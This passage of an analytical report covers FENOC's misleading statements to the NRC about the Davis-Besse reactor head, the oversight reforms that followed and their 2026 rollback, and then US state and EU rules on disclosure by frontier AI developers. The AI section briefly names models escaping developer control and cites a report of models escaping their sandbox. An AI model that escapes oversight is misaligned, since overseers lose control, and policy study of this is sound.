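David Geisen told an NRC investigator that the site vice president was "very upset" by the call, which led to "all sorts of new work activity". The appeals court thought a jury could infer from the pressure on managers that Geisen had a motive to deceive the NRC. But Geisen described a demand for a more convincing case, not an instruction to invent one.

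The timing partly supports the idea that pressure mattered. Five days after the call, Geisen told the NRC that crews had inspected 100 per cent of the head. But FENOC had sent its misleading first letter more than three weeks before the call, so the vice president's reaction cannot explain that letter. The company's preference for a spring inspection might explain it, since Geisen had approved a memorandum in June arguing for one.

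### The openings that nobody cut

The best evidence that cost affected safety work concerns the structure around the vessel head. In March 1990 plant staff proposed cutting several large openings in it, which would have made the head much easier to inspect and clean. The plant dropped the proposal in September 1992, officially because powerful cameras had made the openings unnecessary and crews had cleaned the head successfully in the previous three outages.

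Staff proposed the openings again in May 1994. According to the NRC's task force, the committees that selected projects then postponed the work at least 11 times. They reasoned that safety did not require the openings and that not every other Babcock & Wilcox plant had them. The task force thought the plant's inspection videos clearly showed how hard the head was to inspect and clean.

The task force concluded that cost was the main reason for the delay in adding the openings. This is plausible because the delay continued after the official reasons for it no longer held up. One reason was that better cameras made the openings unnecessary, but Prasoon Goyal reported in 1996 that the camera could reach little of the head. He later told colleagues that every other reactor of this design had the openings.

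Postponing the access openings contributed indirectly to the false letters. With proper access, crews would probably have found the leak, or at least have had a reliable record of which nozzles were clean. Without it, an honest answer to the NRC's questions about past inspections would have damaged FENOC's case for waiting.

The plant had postponed other work in the same way. Workers replaced the leaking flange gaskets over five refuelling outages, partly because managers limited the time for the job in each one. In March 1992 staff found a leak where a vent pipe from the head joined a steam generator. They expected little corrosion and ran the plant for another year before repairing the joint. An NRC inspector remembered that the acid had eaten more than an inch into the metal.

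### Less time and fewer people to check

Schedule pressure had a more direct effect on the cleaning of the head in 2000. A manager who helped control the work during that outage told the NRC's task force that the schedule had been a factor in the decision not to finish the cleaning. Workers removed the cleaning equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge. They moved the head back to the reactor the same day, as the schedule required.

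Under the work order, the crew was to repeat the washing until "most boric acid deposits are removed" or until radiation protection staff told them to stop. The crew recorded that they had completed the job "without deviations", which may have been literally true, but a reader of the work order would not have known that thick deposits remained.

The plant also had fewer engineers to notice problems. Their number fell 44 per cent, from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget shrank by almost 60 per cent after inflation. Eleven of the 21 engineers responsible for plant systems had less than three years' experience in the role. The coordinator of the boric acid programme was also responsible for several other systems, including two that supplied emergency cooling.

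A different engineer ran each of the 1996, 1998 and 2000 inspections, so no one person could easily compare what crews had seen. The task force thought turnover had contributed to this lack of continuity, but it did not study the effects of the budget cuts in detail.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the errors of autumn 2001. Geisen testified that he did not watch the tape of the 1996 inspection. The inspection had lasted one hour, so he could have watched the whole tape in about that time, and he had several weeks between the bulletin and his first presentation to the NRC.

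### Settling for the harmless explanation

The belief that the acid came from leaking flanges also suited the schedule. Plant staff could leave a small flange leak for the next outage, but a leak through a nozzle would have required them to shut down within 36 hours. In August 2002 FENOC's investigators concluded in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes*, a presentation to the NRC, that staff had assumed problems "were not serious unless they were proven to be". Under that assumption, staff could blame the flanges without proof until an engineer proved that a nozzle was leaking.

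A recent leak at the plant had shown the risk of this kind of reasoning. In 1998 acid leaking from a valve near the pressurizer corroded three of the nuts that held the valve together. One lost 30 per cent of its metal, another lost 93 per cent and the third dissolved completely. The NRC cited the company for a violation the following year. Staff then attended a one-hour training session and took a test that included a question about the signs of corrosion.

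Some of the people who took that training worked on the vessel head in 2000 and still did not recognise what the rust-coloured acid meant. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk about the valve at an industry workshop, ending with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!" One of the lessons the engineer listed was that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion.

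This suggests that some people at the plant could have known better, but it does not prove that pressure was to blame. The NRC's task force found that the agency and much of the industry also believed that acid on a hot reactor head would stay dry and do little harm. NRC staff believed this even though they had no power plant to keep running. The incentives at Davis-Besse did not create the belief, but they probably made people there slower to question it.

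### What managers heard and what they signed

FENOC's investigators found that from the mid-1990s managers had become less directly involved in the plant's work, seldom entered the containment building, and relied on their subordinates to raise concerns. But engineers told the task force that staff did not always report problems, because the person who reported one often had to fix it on top of their existing work.

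After the 2000 outage, the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned. They relied on a condition report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes. Someone also raised a concern about how much of the head the crews had cleaned, but the plant's ombudsman, who was supposed to handle such complaints, apparently did not process it.

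By autumn 2001, a senior manager who checked the files could therefore have found both a completed work order and a favourable audit. This supports the view that Guy Campbell, who swore to the letters' accuracy, could have believed them. It also shows how a false statement can seem better supported as it passes through an organisation without anyone rechecking it.

But bad news did sometimes reach managers. One former senior manager watched the video of the head as crews found it in 2000, approved the use of water to clean it, and had no further involvement in the cleaning. Managers also knew that some acid remained when the cleaning equipment was removed. Reliance on others also does not explain why Goyal signed the first letter despite his objections to it.

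### The company's own findings

FENOC's investigators interviewed more than 120 people and reviewed about 700 documents. They concluded that management's "focus on production," combined with doing the minimum that regulations required, had led the plant to accept equipment in poor condition.

They also reported that the bonus scheme for senior staff rewarded production more than safety, but listed this under "other key observations", not as a root cause. The company promised to change the scheme. The presentation gave no bonus amounts and did not link any manager's pay to a particular decision. This is evidence that senior staff had a financial incentive to favour production, but not that anyone misled the NRC for a bonus.

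FENOC had some reason to prefer this explanation. NRC investigators had been examining the accuracy of its letters since April, and a general loss of focus was less damaging than deceit. But the finding also reflected badly on the company's management, which makes it more credible than an excuse that blamed only the engineers.

The main limitation is that the investigators set out to discover why staff had failed to identify corrosion over several years, not why the company had given the NRC false information. Their conclusion is good evidence that a focus on production led to the neglect of the head, but much weaker evidence of what Geisen or Andrew Siemaszko was thinking in October 2001.

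A month later the company presented the results of staff surveys in FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002).

| Statement | 1999 | January 2002 | August 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel free to take safety or quality concerns to management | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| I can challenge a management decision that is not cautious enough | 48 | 81 | 70 |
| Management is willing to listen to problems | 47 | 72 | 63 |
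| The plant's system for correcting problems deals with their root causes | 45 | 75 | 45 |
| Management cares more about resolving safety and quality concerns than about cost or schedule | – | – | 39 |

*Percentage of staff who agreed or strongly agreed. A dash means that no figure is available.*

The 39 per cent figure comes from a survey taken months after workers found the cavity. By then staff had seen the plant closed and their managers replaced, so their answers may not reflect what they thought in 2001. The January 2002 survey was closer to the events, and it gave the most favourable results of the three. Either staff did not feel that production came first, or they were so used to production coming first that the survey did not detect it.

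Surveys taken during the recovery were also inconsistent. In February 2004 the NRC (2004) saw an overall improvement in the plant's safety culture, although some important groups had answered more negatively in November 2003 than in March.

### The industry's confidential reviewer

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, also inspects American plants. It shares the results with each plant's operator but does not publish them. According to INPO, its board consists of senior executives from its member companies. Those companies have an interest in preventing an accident that would damage the whole industry, but the executives are also responsible for running power plants.

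A report that INPO sent its members in November 2002 attributed the decline in standards at Davis-Besse partly to an excessive focus on short-term production goals. This agreed with FENOC's own conclusion, but INPO was writing in hindsight, eight months after the discovery of the corrosion.

INPO's evaluations are confidential, so the public cannot check whether it had identified the plant's focus on production before 2002. The advocacy group Public Citizen did compare INPO's evaluations of 56 nuclear sites with the NRC's in December 1993, and it reported numerous disparities. The NRC responded by reviewing its own assessments of Davis-Besse, but that was eight years before the false letters. The NRC's task force found that some outside reviewers had later noticed the plant's history of leaks and the corroded valve but had not connected them.

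### Other explanations

Many engineers sincerely thought that the acid came from flanges and would not harm the head. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff also expected cracked nozzles to appear at other plants first, because Davis-Besse was relatively new. The NRC answered that staff had treated an unlikely problem as one that "can't happen", and called this "complete denial".

These beliefs explain why the plant restarted with acid on the head and why Siemaszko's table listed flange leaks as the reason nozzles were hidden, but not why FENOC claimed to have seen nozzles that crews had not seen. An engineer certain that the acid was harmless could still have reported how many nozzles it covered.

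Limits on radiation exposure explain why the 1996 inspection was so short, and they gave managers a reasonable objection to an extra outage. FENOC could also have cited the limits to the NRC as a respectable reason for incomplete inspections, but it told the agency that the inspection had covered the entire head.

The NRC's regional and headquarters staff regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer", and the plant's managers believed until the discovery that their system for correcting problems worked well. This may have made FENOC overconfident. The plant's reputation helps explain why managers signed the letters and why NRC inspectors did not investigate the acid more closely, but Geisen could not have learned from it whether a pile of acid was dry.

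Poor records are the strongest alternative explanation, because they can account for some of the errors in the letters themselves. The task force found few reference points on the inspection videos and heard crews who were unsure which nozzle they were looking at. Engineers often did not complete the forms for recording acid leaks, and the plant did not keep all the completed ones. Siemaszko could easily have made mistakes reconstructing three inspections, two of which took place before he joined the plant.

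But careless counting should produce some figures that are too low, and FENOC's count was too high for all three inspections. The company's claims also contradicted some accurate records at the plant, including Goyal's 1996 estimate of how much of the head he had been able to inspect.

FENOC told the NRC that it had good evidence about its nozzles when it did not. Poor records, radiation limits and a mistaken theory about the acid explain only why it lacked the evidence. Its desire to run the reactor until April fits the false claim better, although that desire could have led to wishful thinking as well as to deliberate deceit.

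### Evidence from other workplaces

Studies of other workplaces show that pressure can affect reporting, but their results are mixed. In *Pressure to Produce = Pressure to Reduce Accident Reporting?* (2013), the psychologists Tahira Probst and Maja Graso surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. Miners who felt more pressure to produce had more negative attitudes towards reporting accidents and left more of them unreported.

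This resembles one way pressure could have led to false reports at Davis-Besse, with workers keeping problems to themselves. However, the survey can't show whether the pressure or the underreporting came first, and miners in more dangerous jobs might both feel more pressure and have more accidents to leave out. The study also examined workers who didn't tell their employers about accidents, not companies that gave false information to a regulator.

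In her 2014 paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at American reactors after regulated utilities sold them to companies that earned their money in competitive electricity markets. By some measures, safety improved. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors this way, starting in the late 1990s, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities had kept.

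A likely reason is that breakdowns are expensive for a company that earns money only when its reactor runs. Such a company can gain by spending more on maintenance. FENOC would also have saved a lot of money by maintaining the vessel head properly in the 1990s.

Hausman's results are strong evidence against the idea that a profit motive generally makes nuclear plants less safe. They are less informative about false reports, because she measured outcomes such as unplanned shutdowns and NRC enforcement actions, and a false statement that the agency never discovers would not appear in either. An owner may also have good reasons to maintain a plant over many years and still be tempted to mislead a regulator when an inspection could close it next month.

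*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, examined short-term pressure of that kind by comparing injury rates at American companies with how closely their profits matched stock market analysts' forecasts. Injuries were more common at companies that only just met or beat the forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was associated with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. This pattern resembles what happened during the 2000 outage more than it resembles the false statements in the letters.

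The best evidence that incentives can cause false reports to a regulator comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard.

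Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the change in rules must have caused the difference. But the new rules made auditors more likely to get caught as well as independent of the factory, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of financial pressure. The auditors were also outsiders hired for one task, whereas FENOC's engineers were reporting on their own plant.

### What one case can establish

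There is stronger evidence that schedule and cost pressure caused the neglect of the reactor head than that it caused the false statements in the letters. A manager admitted that the schedule had affected the cleaning in 2000, and the task force attributed the missing access openings mainly to cost. The evidence about the letters is circumstantial. FENOC had a motive, its claims became bolder after the NRC threatened an order, and its errors favoured the shutdown date it wanted.

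FENOC very likely would not have made the false claims if its refuelling outage had already been due in December 2001, because it would have had no delay to justify. In that sense, schedule and cost pressure was probably a necessary part of the explanation.

Schedule and cost pressure was not enough by itself to cause the false reports. All but two of the highly susceptible reactors had plans that met the NRC's deadline, although their owners also lost money during shutdowns. The comparison is imperfect, because the deadline would have been much easier to meet for a plant with an outage already due that autumn. But people within Davis-Besse also responded differently to the pressure. Some resisted it on one occasion and gave way on another, and some never misled anyone. Siemaszko put a hold on the reactor in 2000 to try to get the head cleaned, and Rodney Cook removed a false figure from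 a draft.

The Davis-Besse case also cannot show how often pressure leads a company to deceive its regulator, because investigators had no comparable reason to check the inspection tapes of plants that had not asked for a delay, or of any plant that had exaggerated its inspections but turned out to have a sound reactor head.

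## What did the NRC change, and has it lasted?

After 2002 the NRC made operators inspect their vessel heads directly, and in 2010 one of these inspections found new cracks at Davis-Besse before they caused serious damage. The agency also changed how its own staff look for signs that a plant is neglecting safety, but those changes have not lasted as well. In 2026 the NRC cut routine inspection hours by about 38 per cent and weakened several of the checks it had introduced after Davis-Besse.

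### The task force's recommendations

In a summary of its task force's report, the NRC (2002) gave three reasons why nobody had prevented the corrosion. The agency, the industry and the plant had not followed up on experience at other reactors. Davis-Besse had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together what it knew about the plant. The task force also criticised the agency for accepting the industry's views on nozzle cracking without checking the assumptions behind them.

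The NRC task force's 51 recommendations covered inspections, training, research and record-keeping. The main changes that followed, according to GAO and the NRC's 2014 digest, each addressed a specific failure.

| What had gone wrong | What the NRC changed |
|---|---|
| Old acid hid the nozzles, and a search for deposits could not reveal a crack before it leaked | Operators must inspect the surface of the head and test the nozzles for cracks |
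| NRC staff overlooked evidence of corrosion from other plants and from tests | A central group screens new reports every day and also collects foreign experience |
| Nobody checked whether operators had kept their promises to control boric acid | Staff audit a sample of each operator's commitments every three years |
| Inspectors did not recognise signs of corrosion | Inspectors take training on boric acid and cracked nozzles |
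| The plant kept putting off repairs and improvements | Inspectors look back over five years of records for recurring problems |
| The regional office was short of staff | The NRC aims to keep resident inspector posts at least 90 per cent filled |

Senior NRC managers rejected two recommendations because they thought existing procedures already covered them. One was to review how companies weigh economic factors when they decide on repairs. The other was to change how the agency handled industry research that nobody had formally submitted. Both rejections are hard to defend, because cost had played a part in the missing access openings, and NRC staff had disregarded corrosion tests that nobody had submitted. The agency did accept a related recommendation, and by February 2004 it had told inspectors to consider how schedules affect the amount of work done during refuelling outages.

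Other reforms competed for staff and money. GAO estimated that the new inspections of vessel heads and of plants' systems for correcting problems would take at least 200 extra hours per reactor each year. Inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The NRC had closed its operating experience office of about 33 staff in 1999, and it budgeted for only three more people to run the replacement. The smaller staff may matter less than it seems, because the old office had not identified boric acid as a serious problem either.

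By March 2004 the NRC had completed 21 of the 51 tasks GAO was tracking. It had indefinitely postponed a study of how to estimate the risk from parts with no moving components, such as the vessel head. This delay was significant because the staff's 2001 risk estimate had left out corrosion of the head.

### Direct inspection and the restart

In February 2003 the NRC issued order EA-03-009 to every operator with a susceptible vessel head. Operators had to inspect the surface of the head for leakage and acid, and examine the nozzles with methods that could detect cracks before they leaked. The agency then worked with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to replace the order with permanent requirements in the society's engineering code. Many operators also bought new heads made with more crack-resistant alloys, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse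 Incident*.

The NRC put Davis-Besse under a special oversight process for plants shut down because of poor performance. FENOC had to meet a set of criteria before it could restart the reactor, and its safety culture was one of the last issues the NRC settled. In December 2003 the agency saw significant improvement but doubted that it would last. In a company survey the month before, about 17 per cent of employees and contractors had still said that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues.

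The restart order of early 2004 required FENOC to hire an outside organisation to assess the plant's operations every year for five years. The NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and carried out extra inspections until 2009, when it decided that the company had met the order's conditions.

FENOC chose and paid the assessors, much as the factories in Gujarat had chosen and paid the auditors who falsely passed them. The NRC's extra inspections were an important safeguard because they gave the agency its own evidence about the plant.

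### The cracks of 2010

Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 28 February 2010, and plant staff carried out the inspections that the NRC now required. They looked at every nozzle and tested it with ultrasound. They found signs of flaws in 24 nozzles and small amounts of boric acid on the head, which had not weakened it.

The flaws looked like the same kind of stress corrosion cracking as before, but they had appeared unusually soon, after the replacement head had been in service for only about six years. The NRC attributed the early cracking largely to the head running slightly hotter than expected, and thought the nozzle metal's poor internal structure had probably contributed. A special inspection team concluded that the head was fit to return to service, but the agency required the company to replace it again in 2011. The agency thought the cracking could have led to another event like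 the one in 2002 if the staff had not found it.

This is good evidence for requiring inspections rather than relying on written assurances. In 2001 FENOC argued for waiting, citing past inspections and a calculation of how fast cracks grow. In 2010 it could have made a similar argument more convincingly, because the head was nearly new and the plant had just completed five years of outside assessments. But the argument would have been based on the wrong temperature and a mistaken idea of the metal's quality. The ultrasonic tests didn't depend on either, so they revealed the cracks even though the forecast was wrong.

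The NRC still had to trust the operator to some extent, since plant staff did the testing. But the staff tested all the nozzles by a prescribed method, and the NRC sent a team to check the company's evaluation of the results. In 2001, by contrast, the agency had relied on FENOC's account of old videotapes.

The 2010 inspection is weaker evidence that the NRC had become better at finding unfamiliar problems, because by then it was well known that nozzles could crack and that leaking acid could destroy a vessel head. An inspection rule can specify a test for a known danger, but somebody has to notice a new danger before the agency can write a rule about it.

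### What GAO said was missing

GAO concluded in May 2004 that the reforms made another badly corroded vessel head unlikely in the near future. But it warned that the NRC had no plans to deal with three broader weaknesses. The agency lacked a good way to detect a declining safety culture, a clear process for deciding when to shut down a plant, and a system for checking whether its reforms worked over the long term.

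The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to assess safety culture directly. It argued that such judgements were subjective and examining a company's organisation would come too close to managing it. GAO replied that it wanted the agency to watch for early warnings, not to run the plants. Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and Britain already assessed safety culture at nuclear plants or reviewed the operators' own assessments.

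Later that year the commissioners accepted part of the idea. They asked inspectors to make better use of what they already saw, but again refused to add a separate routine inspection of safety culture and told staff not to survey plant workers. From 2006, inspectors labelled their findings with underlying causes so that the agency could spot patterns, and the agency examined safety culture more closely at plants with worse ratings.

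An NRC staff team reported in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023) that the system had fully met only one of its three objectives. It worked well at plants that already had multiple or repeated serious problems, but was less successful at getting operators to act before their performance declined. GAO had asked for this kind of early warning in 2004. The extra scrutiny would not have helped at Davis-Besse before the cavity was discovered, because it depended on poor ratings and the plant had only good ones.

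The review also found that the NRC had made the system less sensitive in 2015. Before then, two white findings, the second-lowest rating, could lead the agency to examine a plant's safety culture independently. The NRC raised the number to three, apparently without analyzing how this would affect safety culture reviews. Some staff thought the higher threshold was appropriate. The team's suggestions included assessing every plant every two or three years, which it estimated would take 60 to 80 hours.

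**Shutdown decisions.** The NRC told GAO that its existing guidance was adequate for the vast majority of cases, and that its most senior managers could decide the unusual ones. By February 2004 it had finished new guidance on recording its reasons for letting an operator depart from a bulletin's recommendations. The new guidance addressed the complaint that records from 2001 were missing, but not GAO's request for rules on weighing evidence.

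**Long-term checking.** GAO found that NRC task forces had identified similar weaknesses after earlier problems at the Indian Point, Millstone and South Texas plants. All three task forces had criticised inspector training and information sharing. NRC officials agreed that they needed a way to track whether reforms worked, but had no plans to create one. The agency introduced its safety culture programme in 2006 but did not begin a full review of its effectiveness until 2022.

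### Fewer inspections from 2026

Two federal measures prompted the latest changes. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024, required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and focus on credible risks.

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff set out their plan and estimated its effect on a typical site with two pressurised water reactors.

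| Type of inspection | Previous hours per year | Proposed hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with some changes, which they listed in a memorandum to the staff. They kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to abolish, but reduced a new engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy, two NRC engineers, estimated that these decisions would add about 35 hours a year and remove about 117. The total would then be:

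1,245 + 35 − 117 = 1,163 hours

That is a cut of about 42 per cent, unless the NRC spends the saved hours on other inspections, as the two engineers suggested it would.

Several of the plan's changes affect checks that failed at Davis-Besse or that the NRC introduced afterwards. The plan reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion, and the staff cited the industry's performance and a survey to justify the reduction. The plan covers only the NRC's own inspections, so operators must still inspect their vessel heads.

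The commissioners kept the team inspection of how well a plant finds and corrects its problems, but it will now take place every three years with two inspectors, instead of every two years with four. After 2006 the inspection also covered the plant's use of experience from elsewhere, its self-assessments and whether its workers felt free to raise concerns. Those three subjects will now be optional topics for separate annual reviews, and the team will examine only the system for correcting problems. The NRC staff had some reason to question the old inspection, because none of the 12 white findings made under the wider procedure in the past decade came from the team's visits.

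In an earlier decision, in January 2026, the commissioners had also approved broader labels for the causes of inspection findings, which will give inspectors less detail about patterns in safety culture. They decided that several white findings together would no longer move a plant into the category where the NRC considers a separate safety culture evaluation. White problems that operators find themselves will also no longer count towards closer oversight, which may encourage candour, though inspectors will still follow them up.

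The NRC also raised the threshold for including a problem in an inspection report. For equipment that serves as a barrier to radiation, inspectors will generally need to show that the problem actually affected its performance. A loss of safety margin will not be enough if the equipment still works. Operators will still have to correct smaller violations, but a similar threshold kept the leakage at Davis-Besse out of inspection reports in 2000.

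Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work of regional specialists. Davis-Besse had two in 2000, and neither recognised the rust on the head as a danger, so the training the commissioners ordered for the new work will be important. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below the 90 per cent staffing target in 2025, although staffing was better than in previous years. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency as a whole had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

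### The arguments over the cuts

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a 2026 press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety. The staff's figures support the claim that safety has improved. Events that raised the risk of core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and unplanned reactor shutdowns roughly halved. NEI, the industry's trade association, argued in *Accelerating NRC Reform Industry Recommendations* that modernised oversight would improve safety by directing resources to the most important risks. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reported that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top performance category.

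These are good reasons to think that the average plant is safer than in 2000. They are weaker evidence that inspectors can safely look less often for hidden damage, because Davis-Besse also had top ratings while its vessel head was corroding. The staff listed this kind of risk among the drawbacks, writing that "some latent issues may be missed" without large team inspections. The higher reporting threshold will reduce the number of minor findings even if plants get no safer, so a fall in that number will not show that the cuts have worked.

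The official who signed for Region III, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the plan, according to its sign-off sheet. The staff said they had considered a formal objection to the new reporting threshold, but the NRC has not published the objection.

Outside critics have focused on the agency's independence. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...*, a CNN report from before the March vote, Nilsen described how the White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. An anonymous NRC employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would miss things. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said that reducing inspections was not wrong in itself but that the agency had to check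 the results.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to a separate change to security exercises, in which mock attackers test a plant's defences. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he complained that NRC staff would only watch exercises run by the plants themselves. The agency would then depend more on operators' own tests.

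In September 2026, the NRC proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules that would also apply to existing plants, according to ISSSource's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The power company Vistra now owns Davis-Besse and plans to increase the plant's output, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026).

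The NRC's staff aim to finish reviewing the new inspection programme by December 2028, and the commissioners have said that the agency could adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. The commissioners also suspended a review of the existing engineering inspections, due after January 2027, so the agency will replace those inspections before completing the review meant to show how well they worked. The commissioners ordered a new review two years after the revised inspections begin.

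## What must AI developers tell governments, and what pressure are they under?

The largest AI developers must now give American states and the European Union written accounts of how they manage catastrophic risks. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. State officials will mostly see the companies' own summaries rather than the underlying test results. Employees and outside critics have described commercial pressure on safety work at several developers, but this evidence does not establish that any developer lied to a regulator.

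### What the three state laws share

Three state measures have nearly identical main provisions: California's SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They apply to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

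The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

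Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

The developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully drop a promise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

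All three laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A literally true statement can therefore break the law if it leaves a false impression. Developers have a defence if they show both that they made the statement in good faith and that it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still be a violation. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones.

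The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
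| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

*In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.*

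New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's rules could become stricter, because the office that administers it can consider requiring more information, including details after an incident.

Federal rules could also replace some of the state duties. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

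### Who can check what a developer says

SB 53 gives no official the right to run a developer's model or demand its test logs. California's Attorney General could seek this evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. The New York and Illinois laws do not give officials routine access either.

| What the developer provides | What officials see | Who else can check it against the evidence |
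|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published text, with any redactions | In Illinois, an auditor from 2028 |
| Report on a newly released model | Published summaries of the risk assessments and results | In Illinois, an auditor from 2028 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | A confidential summary | In Illinois, an auditor from 2028 |
| Incident report | The date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies | Nobody with a right of access under the state laws |
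| Illinois audit report | A redacted copy | The auditor who wrote it |
| Safety documents under the EU's AI Act | The documents, and further information on request | Independent experts, if the European Commission appoints them to evaluate the model |

*Developers can also let outside evaluators in voluntarily. The first four rows describe the state laws.*

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit is the only regular outside check in the three laws. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. These materials could include test logs, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material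 deviations. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the developer's tests.

The audit covers the section of the law that contains the framework, the public reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reports are in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to look for incidents the developer failed to report.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Officials receive only a redacted copy of the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

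The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials stronger powers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries that risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

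Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the Commission check a developer's claims directly, by demanding documents and by running its own evaluation of a model, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission is not obliged to test every model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers.

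Analysts disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, though they also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives reports under the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

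The text of SB 53 supports the critics here, because it requires developers to disclose information but doesn't give officials a way to check it. Enforcement may improve as the state gains expertise. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

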